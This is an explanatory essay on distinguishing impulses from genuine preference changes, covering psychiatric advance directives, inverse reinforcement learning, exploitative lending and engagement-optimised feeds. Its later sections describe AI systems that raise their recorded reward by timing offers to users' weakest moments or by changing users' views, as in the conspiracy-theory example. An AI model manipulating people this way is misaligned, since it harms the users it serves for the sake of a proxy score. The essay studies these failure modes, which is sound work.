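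The habit needs exceptions, though, since a member who has torn a muscle should reconsider. But a member whose judgement has shifted can easily persuade herself that an exception applies. Avoiding the question also protects a resolution poorly if someone else raises it. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that the biggest problem with economists' models of self-control is that resolutions in them can't survive re-examination under temptation. George Ainslie's idea that people treat today's choice as a precedent is one way to fix this, because it gives the member a reason to go in that she still finds convincing when she examines it.

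Michael Bratman asks when it is rational to stick to a plan even if one would now prefer an alternative. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he imagines a pianist who performs every night and has decided not to drink wine at dinner beforehand, because it spoils his playing. At dinner, he would rather have a glass. Bratman thinks the pianist has reason to keep to the plan if, at the end of the evening, he would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having dropped it.

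Bratman uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to show that this *no-regret* condition excludes some plans. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin will make them ill for a day. The money arrives before it is time to drink. By then, drinking would bring only illness and later regret, so Bratman sees no reason to follow through. The Russian's plan also fails the test, because the older man will regret having signed if his wife holds him to it.

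The condition, however, depends on how much past discomfort matters to people. Suppose a gym session brings 40 units of discomfort and, later, 30 units of benefit. Even someone with no present bias should skip it. But a member who has finished the session has only the benefit still to come, and may well be glad she went. If past discomfort fades, people will look back favourably on almost any plan that puts the unpleasant part first. To use regret as evidence, we would need to know how much weight people give to what is already over, and Bernheim and Rangel say no choice can reveal this.

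### Directives that bind a future patient

Psychiatry has real cases of this kind. In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person states, while well, how they want doctors to treat them if they become too ill to decide. Most directives list preferences about medicines, hospitals and people to contact. A *self-binding directive* also asks doctors to admit or treat the person even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008.

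Bipolar disorder is the usual example. After several manic episodes, a man may know that they start with a week of sleeping three hours a night and spending heavily, and that he will then refuse all help. He writes a directive asking his doctors to admit him at that point. When the time comes, he tells them that he has never felt better and that a duller, more frightened man wrote the directive.

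Parfit's rule about promises fits the manic patient's case well. The doctors needn't decide that he is a different person, only that he is not of sound mind and so can't release them from their promise. Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives a similar answer if there is evidence, apart from the refusal itself, that mania is distorting how he understands his situation. For people whose own choices are nearly all suspect, as in severe dementia, they suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose judgement is unimpaired. A directive is better because it records a choice by the same person. The doctors can learn little either way from the manic patient's sincerity, as Holton would predict.

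Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder and analysed the written answers of 565 of them. About 82 per cent favoured self-binding directives, most of them saying that illness distorts their thinking. About 12 per cent rejected the directives, some because of practical doubts and others because they considered their thinking when unwell to be valid. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, and they described what they would want, not how it felt when doctors carried out a directive.

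There is very little evidence from people whose doctors have enforced their advance directives against them. The nearest substitute is research on involuntary or reluctant patients, most of whom had asked for nothing in advance. William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed American psychiatric patients at admission and again some weeks after they left hospital. Of those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be there, about half later said that they had needed it. Only about 5 per cent of those who had accepted the need for admission later said that it had been unnecessary. Patients who had felt coerced still felt so afterwards, and they weren't generally grateful, even if they agreed that they had needed hospital.

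Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) followed involuntary patients in England for a year. About 40 per cent of those they could still interview thought their admission had been justified. The researchers had lost touch with about half of the original group, whose views may have differed.

These figures show that later agreement is common enough to take seriously, and that views change mostly in that direction. They don't support a general presumption that patients will come to agree with their treatment. The psychiatrist Alan Stone suggested in the 1970s that compulsory treatment is justified if the patient would later be thankful for it. But the treatment itself may produce the agreement. A patient who has spent a month among people who regard his refusal as a symptom may learn to describe it that way too.

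A self-binding directive partly answers this, because the patient's approval came before the treatment but after earlier episodes. Someone who was well, fell ill, recovered and then wrote the directive has experienced both states, which neither the young Russian nor week-0 Ann had done. That experience is a better reason for deferring to him than the fact that he decided first. The reason is strongest for people with a history of similar episodes and weak for someone who has only read about mania.

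### Signs of impulse and signs of change

People who have to judge a change of mind look for several signs, and each of them can mislead.

Departing from a plan only when the reward is within reach suggests an impulse. The week-4 question about distant payments uses this sign to tell Ann from Ben. But Dan, who sensibly doubts the payer, would answer it as Ann does. Schwarz's wine drinker also looks impulsive until we learn that he just avoids drinking two days running. Favouring the present doesn't imply a broken plan either. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for a wider class of models, and note that such preferences need not be inconsistent over time.

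When people return to their earlier preference once the moment has passed, that also suggests they acted on impulse, but a small study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) provides a counterexample. A month before labour, the women generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, many wanted it, and a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back. Present bias would produce this pattern, but it's hard to call the request in labour a mistake, because the women knew more about the pain while they were feeling it than they did a month before or after.

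People can persist in a new choice without changing their view, although we tend to infer a lasting change when the choice persists. A gym member who intends every day for two months to cancel tomorrow has wanted to cancel all along. A new preference can also persist without the person having reconsidered it, as when dementia alters what someone asks for. And a change can be genuine but short-lived, if events soon give the person a good reason to change again.

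Later regret doesn't always show that a choice was a lapse. Carol may regret missing the $110 once the bill is a distant memory, even though taking the $100 was the right decision. People can also regret having been too disciplined. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) asked students about their winter breaks and found that regret about having had too little fun was stronger for a break a year earlier than for a recent one, while regret about having done too little work was weaker. Whether the students seem to have had too little self-control or too much therefore depends partly on when they are asked.

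Philosophers tend to trust endorsement on reflection more than any other sign. Holton's judgement shift is a reason to be cautious about reflection during temptation, but reflection in calmer conditions can still support both sides. The Russian endorses giving away his estate after thinking hard about it at 25, and endorses keeping it after thinking hard about it again at 50.

Persistence, regret and the return of the old ranking also become visible only afterwards, when the doctor or the pension scheme has already had to act. Beforehand, they can only ask about distant dates and invite the person to think it over. When the situation recurs, as with bipolar episodes or weekly groceries, earlier occasions can provide the missing evidence, but the Russian will inherit only once and so has no earlier occasion to draw on.

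## Inferring what an inconsistent person values

A doctor or a pension scheme can at least ask people what they meant, but a film service or a route planner usually has only a record of what they did. Its designers want software to work out from that record what people want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that attempts this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given *rewards*, numbers that score each action in each situation, and finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the behaviour.

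Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why it is useful to infer rewards from behaviour. Chess has an obvious reward (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but cleaning a table doesn't, so it is easier to infer the reward from watching someone do it. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest application so far, researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

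The method has four steps:

1. Describe the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and where each action leads.
2. Record how often they take each action in each situation.
3. Assume a *model of choice*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour.
4. Search for the rewards that, under this rule, best reproduce the record.

The usual rule in step 3 is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people mostly choose well and sometimes slip:

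probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(κ × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, and κ (kappa) measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. At κ = 0 they choose at random, and at κ = 1 they choose an action worth 1 more than its rival about 2.7 times as often as the rival. Rawat and Rust point out that economists who study dynamic discrete choice use the same formula but interpret it differently. To them, people always choose what is best, and the apparent slips come from influences that the analyst can't see.

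Step 3 is unavoidable because the same behaviour is consistent with almost any set of rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of someone who moves from one place to another. They might like the second place, dislike the first, be indifferent, or be trying to minimise the opposite set of rewards. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right combination of rewards and choice rule.

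### Two histories of one gym membership

The gym example shows how much the values we infer depend on the discounting rule we assume. A naive hyperbolic discounter whose values never change pays 1 to join and then skips the exercise, which has a cost of 16 and a later benefit of 30.

Someone who doesn't discount at all could leave the same record. Suppose that when he joins, he expects exercise itself to be worth −16 to him, not counting its benefit of 30, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. After he joins, the −16 falls to −31, perhaps because he has permanently come to dislike gyms. Exercising is now worth −31 + 30 = −1, so he goes home.

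An analyst who could see how often people hesitate might notice that joining was worth 13 to him and only 1 to her. But if the cost had risen from 28 to 31, joining would also have been worth 1 to him, and the Boltzmann rule would have given them both the same probability of joining.

We can tell them apart by offering membership a second time. Nothing has changed for her, so joining looks worth 1 again and she joins. For him it is now worth −1 − 31 + 30 = −2, so he refuses. This test works only if she is still naive. If she has learned from the first failure to foresee a second, she will refuse too and look like someone whose values have changed.

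The test fails completely when tastes fluctuate. Suppose a third person doesn't discount, and the burden of exercise for him is 31 on nine days in ten and 16 on the other. He doesn't know in advance which it will be. On a good day exercise is worth 14 to him and on a bad day he goes home, so joining is worth −1 + 0.1 × 14 = 0.4. He therefore joins whenever he is asked, but goes home nine times in ten.

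| Person | Value of joining, first offer | Value of exercising, once there | Value of joining, second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, hyperbolic discounting, naive | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No discounting, cost rises from 16 to 31 | 13 | −1 | −2 |
| No discounting, cost rises from 28 to 31 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| No discounting, cost of 31 on nine days in ten | 0.4 | −1 on a bad day | 0.4 |

More offers would help a little, because the third person will exercise eventually, but he has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of joining ten times without exercising once. If his tastes depend on the place instead of the day, more offers don't help at all. Someone who rates the effort of exercise as 16 at every sign-up desk and as 31 in every changing room, and who never learns to expect the difference, will always behave like the naive hyperbolic discounter.

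### Alice and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early attempt to infer a person's values and bias together. It uses a *gridworld*, a simple map made of squares, on which an imaginary person called Alice looks for somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops at the second doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor route whatever she likes, because if she had wanted a doughnut she could have gone to the first branch, which was nearer.

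Temptation explains why Alice sets off for the café but stops for a doughnut. In the model, each meal has an immediate value and a delayed one, and a delay of d steps divides the value by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. Suppose k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival. The nearer doughnut branch is five steps from the start and the second is six. The café is eight steps away, and its meal is worth 15 one step after arrival. At the start, the doughnut is worth 8/6 ≈ 1.3 to Alice and the meal 15/10 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 8 and the meal only 15/4 = 3.75.

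Her route also puts upper and lower limits on how much she values the café. With these numbers, if the meal were worth less than about 13, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more than 32, she would have walked past the second. Evans and colleagues' program similarly finds that if Alice is naive, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by too much.

The program infers whether Alice is naive instead of assuming it. It describes a person by their beliefs about which places are open, how much they value each place, whether they discount and, if so, whether they foresee it, how strongly they discount, and how erratic their choices are. It starts with every value in a set range equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given the route the person took. For Alice, the likely explanations are that she is naive or that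 her choices are very erratic.

Beth takes a longer route to the café, one that bypasses the second doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and steering clear of temptation. Or, if the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. Both explanations fit the route, so the program keeps both.

With more journeys, a model that accounts for time inconsistency gives different results from one that ignores it. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and ate at the café once, taking the long route there. The model with time inconsistency gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, while the model without it inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to error.

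Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. In the first experiment, 120 people saw a route like Alice's or Beth's after two earlier journeys that suggested a liking for the café, and they found temptation, or the avoidance of it, the most plausible explanation. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for them and for the model, but false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both. In the third, 50 people saw the three journeys, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café.

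That last figure had a margin of 7 points either way, so an even split is within range. It shows that people don't simply count choices, since the count favoured doughnuts two to one, but it only weakly supports the model's exact answer. There is also no true answer to compare it with, because Alice and Beth are imaginary, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Their model also gives each person a single set of values, with no term for a taste that shifts from one day to the next, although one explanation in the first experiment was that the person just wanted variety.

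### What unlimited data leaves open

Three journeys are very little evidence, so it is natural to hope that a long enough record would settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that it doesn't, even for someone with no present bias. Suppose the analyst knows exactly how often a person takes each action, how reliable they are (κ) and their discount factor δ. The rewards that fit are

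reward = (1/κ) × log(share of times chosen) + v(here) − δ × v(next)

where v assigns a number to each situation, and the analyst can choose those numbers freely. Where an action has several possible results, v(next) is the average over them. Counting explains why. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The shares in each situation add up to 1, so the record contains only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined.

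Skalse and Abate prove the equivalent for people who discount in other ways. What naive or sophisticated behaviour reveals is how much better one action looks to the person than another in the same situation. It doesn't reveal the overall level in any situation. Two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ (phi) that depends on the situation s and not on the action a. Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a as the naive or sophisticated person sees it.

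This matters because the levels determine what would be best for someone who didn't discount in that way. Suppose the analyst knows that the gym member is naive and knows her exact discount function. Her record still fits both the original values and those of someone who gets a pleasure worth 1 from signing up, dislikes exercise by 1 and gets no benefit from it.

- With the original values, joining looks worth 1 and exercising at the gym looks worth −1, as before.
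- With the alternative values, joining looks worth 1, since she expects to go home afterwards, and exercising looks worth −1.

The two match exactly, so no amount of data about these choices could tell them apart. Yet a patient person with the original values would join and exercise, while one with the alternative values would join and go home. An adviser who took the long-run view and held her to exercising would help her if she had the original values, but would make her miserable for no benefit if she had the alternative ones.

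Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where each episode ends after a limited number of steps, any rewards can be replaced by others that produce the same behaviour but make a different policy best for an exponential discounter with factor δ. This holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated people unless their weight on the next period, relative to now, equals δ. In the quasi-hyperbolic model that weight is βδ, so the exception never applies to someone with a β below 1 whom we want to judge by their own δ. A second theorem shows that for people whose weights match the exponential discounter's at the first step but differ later, the same problem always arises in some environment.

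The theorems show only that a rival set of rewards exists, which may be implausible, and medical evidence on exercise already counts heavily against the alternative above. They also apply only to behaviour in a single environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing an exponential discounter in two sufficiently different environments can recover the person's rewards up to a constant, and the gym example suggests how this might work for someone with present bias. A binding booking for next week's session is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her under the original values, so she would accept it, but −1/2 under the alternative values, so she would refuse.

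This test requires her values to be the same when she books as they were at the gym door. Skalse and Abate hold the rewards fixed, so their results describe the uncertainty that remains after we have ruled out a change of mind. If values can change, the record is more ambiguous. It also fits the person whose cost rose from 28 to 31, along with all the rival explanations that his choices can't exclude.

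Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, infer more by making stronger assumptions. They study automated investment advice and find conditions under which a client's spending and investment choices reveal both her utility functions and how she weights the future, without assuming a constant discount rate. But they assume that her utility functions don't change and that she keeps track of the discounting accumulated since the start, so she keeps following her original weights, as a resolute person would. The method therefore doesn't cover a client who plans to save and then spends the money.

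### Someone who is still finding out

The man who gave up the gym may have found out only by going that the burden of exercise had always been 31, rather than changing his mind or giving in to an impulse. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, using the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The observer sees which films the user chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

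They first assume that the user is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total enjoyment the user has lost compared with always picking the best option, and a no-regret learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then follow a simple rule and assume that the user's latest choice is their favourite. When the user faces the same choice repeatedly, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the user's own.

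The rule identifies only the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how strongly a no-regret learner prefers one option to another. Someone who settles on thrillers early may never show whether comedies are a close second or a distant one. If the user instead converges to Boltzmann choices, they still occasionally pick second-best options, so averaging over the record recovers the strength of their preferences.

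It makes sense to trust a learner's latest choice, but not Alice's, which is the doughnut shop. Yet the learner and Alice both start towards one thing and later choose another. The guarantee assumes that the person's true rewards are fixed and that the person gets better at pursuing them, and neither assumption can be confirmed from a record of choices.

### Change or noise in moral answers

Impulses complicate all these examples. They are largely absent when people answer questions about other people's lives, since the person answering gets no immediate reward from either option. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, drinking before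 the diagnosis and time on the waiting list.

The study ran for up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of these appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who drop out may be less careful than those who stay, so the instability in the full group could well be greater.

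On average, participants changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. They changed more often when the features favoured different options and when they had to weigh many features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't pure chance. But someone with fixed views would also make more mistakes on hard questions, as the Boltzmann rule predicts when two options are nearly equal.

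To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split people at the median on both measures:

| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important features |
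| Steady answers, shifting models | 49 | The same, from a more complicated starting point |
| Changing answers, steady models | 55 | Went on weighing many features |
| Changing answers, shifting models | 153 | Weighed many features, with weights that moved a good deal |

The first two groups simplified their decisions. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the details, in which case a hospital should prefer their earlier answers. Or answering may have helped them work out what they thought, in which case it should prefer the later ones. The last group's shifting weights are also hard to interpret. If someone answers erratically, the fitted model will differ each time even if their view never changes. The study's measure of shift also adds up the differences between sessions, so it can never fall.

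The instability made people's choices harder to predict for the systems the researchers trained. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Part of the increase in errors is unavoidable, because if someone departs at random from their usual answer one time in five, nobody can predict more than 80 per cent of their answers.

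The pattern over time is more informative. In the last group, predictions from networks trained on the first, third or fourth session got worse as more questions went by. Constant noise would make predictions poor from the start but not worse over time, so something was changing, possibly people's moral views or their attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, don't show why a person changed, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons.

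The same question arises for chatbots, which developers train partly on people's ratings of possible replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings reflect no preference, while others reflect one the rater made up on the spot or a badly worded question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

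They treat consistency over time as one sign of a genuine preference. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it sorts Ann and Ben badly. Ann would pass because she takes the immediate $100 every time, while Ben would fail because he became less patient between sessions, even though he meant both answers.

Asking people for their reasons can also be unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which raters didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Someone who can't tell that an answer isn't theirs may not be able to say reliably why they gave the original one.

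### Fitting bias and change together

Recent methods tend to relax one assumption at a time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates what a chooser values along with several flaws in how it chooses, including discounting, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a habit of repeating earlier actions, and lapses. The choosers are language models, however, and none of these flaws is a change in what the chooser values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* instead lets rewards vary over time and looks for the reward history with the fewest changes among the many that fit.

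Suppose a naive gym member accepts five offers and goes home each time. A method that allows for changing values but not for bias can fit this behavior only if her dislike of exercise rose at the first visit, fell before the second offer, rose again at the second visit, and so on, for a total of nine changes of taste. A method that allows for bias needs only a single fixed β. With one offer, the two explanations are much closer, since one change of taste is about as simple as one bias.

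A method that allowed for both present bias and changed preferences could use repetition as evidence. If it favored explanations with few changes in taste, it would infer present bias after five offers. This is often sensible, but the conclusion comes from favoring few changes rather than from the data. The method would tend to misjudge anyone whose tastes really do come and go, like the man for whom exercise is too hard on nine days in ten. To avoid this, the analyst would need evidence beyond his choices, such as how he slept or what he said when someone asked him at the door.

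## What happens when a system treats impulses as new preferences

A film service or shopping assistant can rarely tell an impulse from a change of taste, so the easiest rule is to trust the latest choice. The rule works well if the person is still learning what they like and the system only watches. It causes trouble if the system also decides what to offer and when:

1. The system treats a person's latest choice as their preference.
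2. It also controls which offers it makes and when it makes them.
3. Because of step 1, it counts every accepted offer as a benefit to the person.
4. People accept more offers, and worse ones, when their resolve is weak.
5. The system therefore scores best by making offers when resolve is weakest.

Suppose Ann, whose β is 0.9, holds a claim to $110 in week 5. In week 4 the system offers her $100 now for the claim. The claim feels worth $99 to her, so she accepts, and the system credits her with a gain of $1. In week 0 she valued the claim at $9 more than $100 in week 4, so by that earlier ranking she has lost $9. The buyer pays $100 and collects $110 a week later, making $10. If Ann received such a claim every week and sold each one the same way, the buyer would make $520 in a year, while the system would record a gain of $52 for her.

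The timing matters because the same $100 doesn't tempt her from a distance. If the system had asked in week 3 whether she would take $100 in week 4, she would have refused. It matters even more if her β varies over the day:

| Time of offer | β | What the claim feels worth | Response to $100 now | Gain the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.95 | $104.50 | Refuses | None |
| Afternoon | 0.90 | $99 | Accepts | $1 |
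| Late evening | 0.80 | $88 | Accepts | $12 |

A system working for the buyer would make its offer late in the evening, when it could buy the claim for little more than $88. A system whose designers cared only about Ann would do the same, because that is when it would record the biggest gain for her.

Now suppose Ann really has changed her mind, as Ben did, and has a weekly discount factor of 0.85 and no present bias. The claim is worth $93.50 to her, so selling it for $100 gains her $6.50. Step 1 is now true, and the system is right to count her acceptance as a benefit, but step 4 fails, and step 5 fails with it. She would accept the same terms in the morning or the evening, and she would have accepted them in week 3, when $100 a week away was worth $85 to her and $110 two weeks away was worth about $79.50. The buyer still makes $10, but that profit doesn't depend on catching her at a weak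 moment.

### Loans designed for people who misjudge themselves

Firms can profit from weak moments without any software. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) builds on earlier theory by DellaVigna and Malmendier, the economists who studied the gym records. In that theory, firms design contracts around what customers misjudge, such as how much they will use a service and how likely they are to cancel. Firms charge more than cost for tempting goods, shift fees later in the contract and make it costly to switch to another firm. Only naive customers lose by this, because the others anticipate it.

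Heidhues and Kőszegi apply the idea to credit. Someone borrows an amount c, then repays q next month and r the month after. When she signs, the loan is worth

c − k(q) − k(r)

to her, where k is the hardship of a repayment and rises faster as the repayment gets larger. When the first repayment is due, she instead chooses whatever makes k(q) + β·k(r) smallest. She expects to use a β that is higher than her true one.

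Suppose k(x) = x²/100, her true β is 0.8, and lenders compete until they make no profit at an interest rate of zero. The best loan for her is $100, repaid in two instalments of $50, which is worth 100 − 25 − 25 = 50. A borrower who knew her own β would take that loan on terms that left her no choice later. Lenders can attract the borrower who misjudges herself by offering $112.50 and two ways to repay:

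- $75 next month and nothing afterwards
- $50 next month and $62.50 the month after

She expects to repay the $75, which makes the loan look worth 112.50 − 56.25 = 56.25. When the month comes, the hardship of the other schedule feels like 25 + 0.8 × 39.06 = 56.25, the same as repaying the $75, so any small inducement makes her switch. By switching, she puts off paying $25 and owes $62.50 later in exchange. The loan is then worth 112.50 − 25 − 39.06 = 48.44, less than the plain one. If her β were 0.5, lenders would offer her $150, and she would end up with 25, half of what the plain loan is worth.

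These loan terms do not depend on how much a borrower overestimates her self-control. One who thinks her β is 0.81 gets the same loan as one who thinks it is 1. Competition doesn't protect her, because lenders compete on the repayment schedule she expects to use. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that even a small overestimate can be costly. They also find that people who underestimate their self-control lose nothing.

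They propose banning large penalties for putting off small amounts, so that a loan charges one interest rate on any deferred repayment. At 25 per cent, a borrower with a β of 0.8 would repay equal amounts in both months. If she thought her β was 0.81, she would expect to repay only about 1 per cent more in the first month than in the second, so a small misjudgement would have a small effect. US rules from 2008 and 2009 moved in this direction by limiting penalties on mortgages and certain credit-card charges. Opponents said the rules would reduce lending. The model also predicts less lending, but it implies that borrowers would benefit, because they had been borrowing too much.

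Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that such contracts can't be explained by unbiased borrowers who don't know whether they will have cash next month, because lenders would then charge more for a loan that is cheap to reschedule, as airlines do for flexible tickets. That is a reasonable argument that misjudgement is the cause. But their model leaves out default and gives borrowers no chance to learn from earlier loans, so it may exaggerate the harm to experienced borrowers.

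The misjudgement can be about the good rather than about self-control. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) models a firm whose customers don't realise that the good is addictive. The firm sets all its prices when the customer signs up, before the customer has learned anything from using the good.

### A well-meaning platform

Unlike the lenders, who know what they are doing, a platform may feed its users' impulses by mistake. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest who emptied it may have been hoping the host would take it away.

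In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The forward-looking self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the forward-looking self wants, so the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The expected results are

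value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user values, and the second covers the part when she would like to leave but doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Value to the user |
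|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None; she stays away | 0 |

A platform that takes longer visits as a sign that users are happier will keep raising p. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. Just beyond that level she quits altogether, so the platform sees viewing grow steadily and then stop without warning. If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, by raising q to about 0.93 with p at zero, she would also view 14 items, but the visit would be worth 7 to her instead of 1.

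Moreish content isn't always bad in the model, because people can also value what hooks them. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a visit of 11 items is worth 6 to her. A platform that maximises viewing would raise p to about 0.9, where she views nearly 19 items and gains nothing.

The user in this model is sophisticated, so she stays away once visits stop being worthwhile. A naive user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 would keep visiting, because she expects each visit to be worth 4 when it is worth 5 − 9 = −4. The model also treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones, as its designers acknowledge. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos was a good evening would reject the value column, but not the viewing figures.

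### What people say about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far a real platform's ranking departs from what its users say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They showed people both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

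People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the plain feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75. Across all tweets, the ones the algorithm selected expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

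Earlier randomised tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm's feed kept people on the platform longer. So for political content, at least, engagement conflicts with people's stated wishes. The gap is modest, and there is no gap for all tweets together. On this evidence, engagement is a slightly misleading guide to what people say they want, mainly on subjects that make them angry.

The audit also doesn't show that impulse causes the gap. Someone might reply to an infuriating tweet because they think it needs an answer, and still say they would rather not see more like it. People may also answer the way they think they should. Each person answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in one sitting, so the audit can't show whether their wishes or feelings changed over time. The sample was younger and more Democratic than a national survey's sample of Twitter users.

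### Systems that change what people want

The audit and the party host both treat people's wishes as something that exists before the system acts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They extend the standard model behind reinforcement learning to allow for people who change, and call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

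- a set of situations, s
- a set of actions the system can take, a
- a set of the person's possible "cognitive states", θ (theta), covering anything that affects how they judge an action, such as tastes, beliefs and moods
- a rule giving the probability of each next situation *and* each next cognitive state, after any action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores what happens as a person in that state would score it

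In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores the first round −100. That round turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore gets a higher total by converting him, although the original Bob would have objected throughout.

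An impulse may not be a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues think that passing states such as hunger generally shouldn't count as changes in someone's reward function. But current methods of learning rewards don't distinguish such states from preferences, so a system trained on people's reactions will treat a craving the same way as a conviction. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could recover a single underlying "true" reward function.

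The table applies eight objectives that a designer could give the system to the offer of $100 for a claim to $110. The objectives differ mainly in whose scores count. Ann scores the sale at −9 before the offer and +1 when she sees the money, then returns to her earlier ranking afterwards. Ben used to score the sale at −4.50 and now scores it at +6.50, a lasting change that happened without the system's help.

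| Objective | Whose scores count | Offer to Ann (impulse)? | Offer to Ben (lasting change)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | Yes |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | No | Yes |
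| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | No | Yes |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become; none may be worse off than with no system | No | No |

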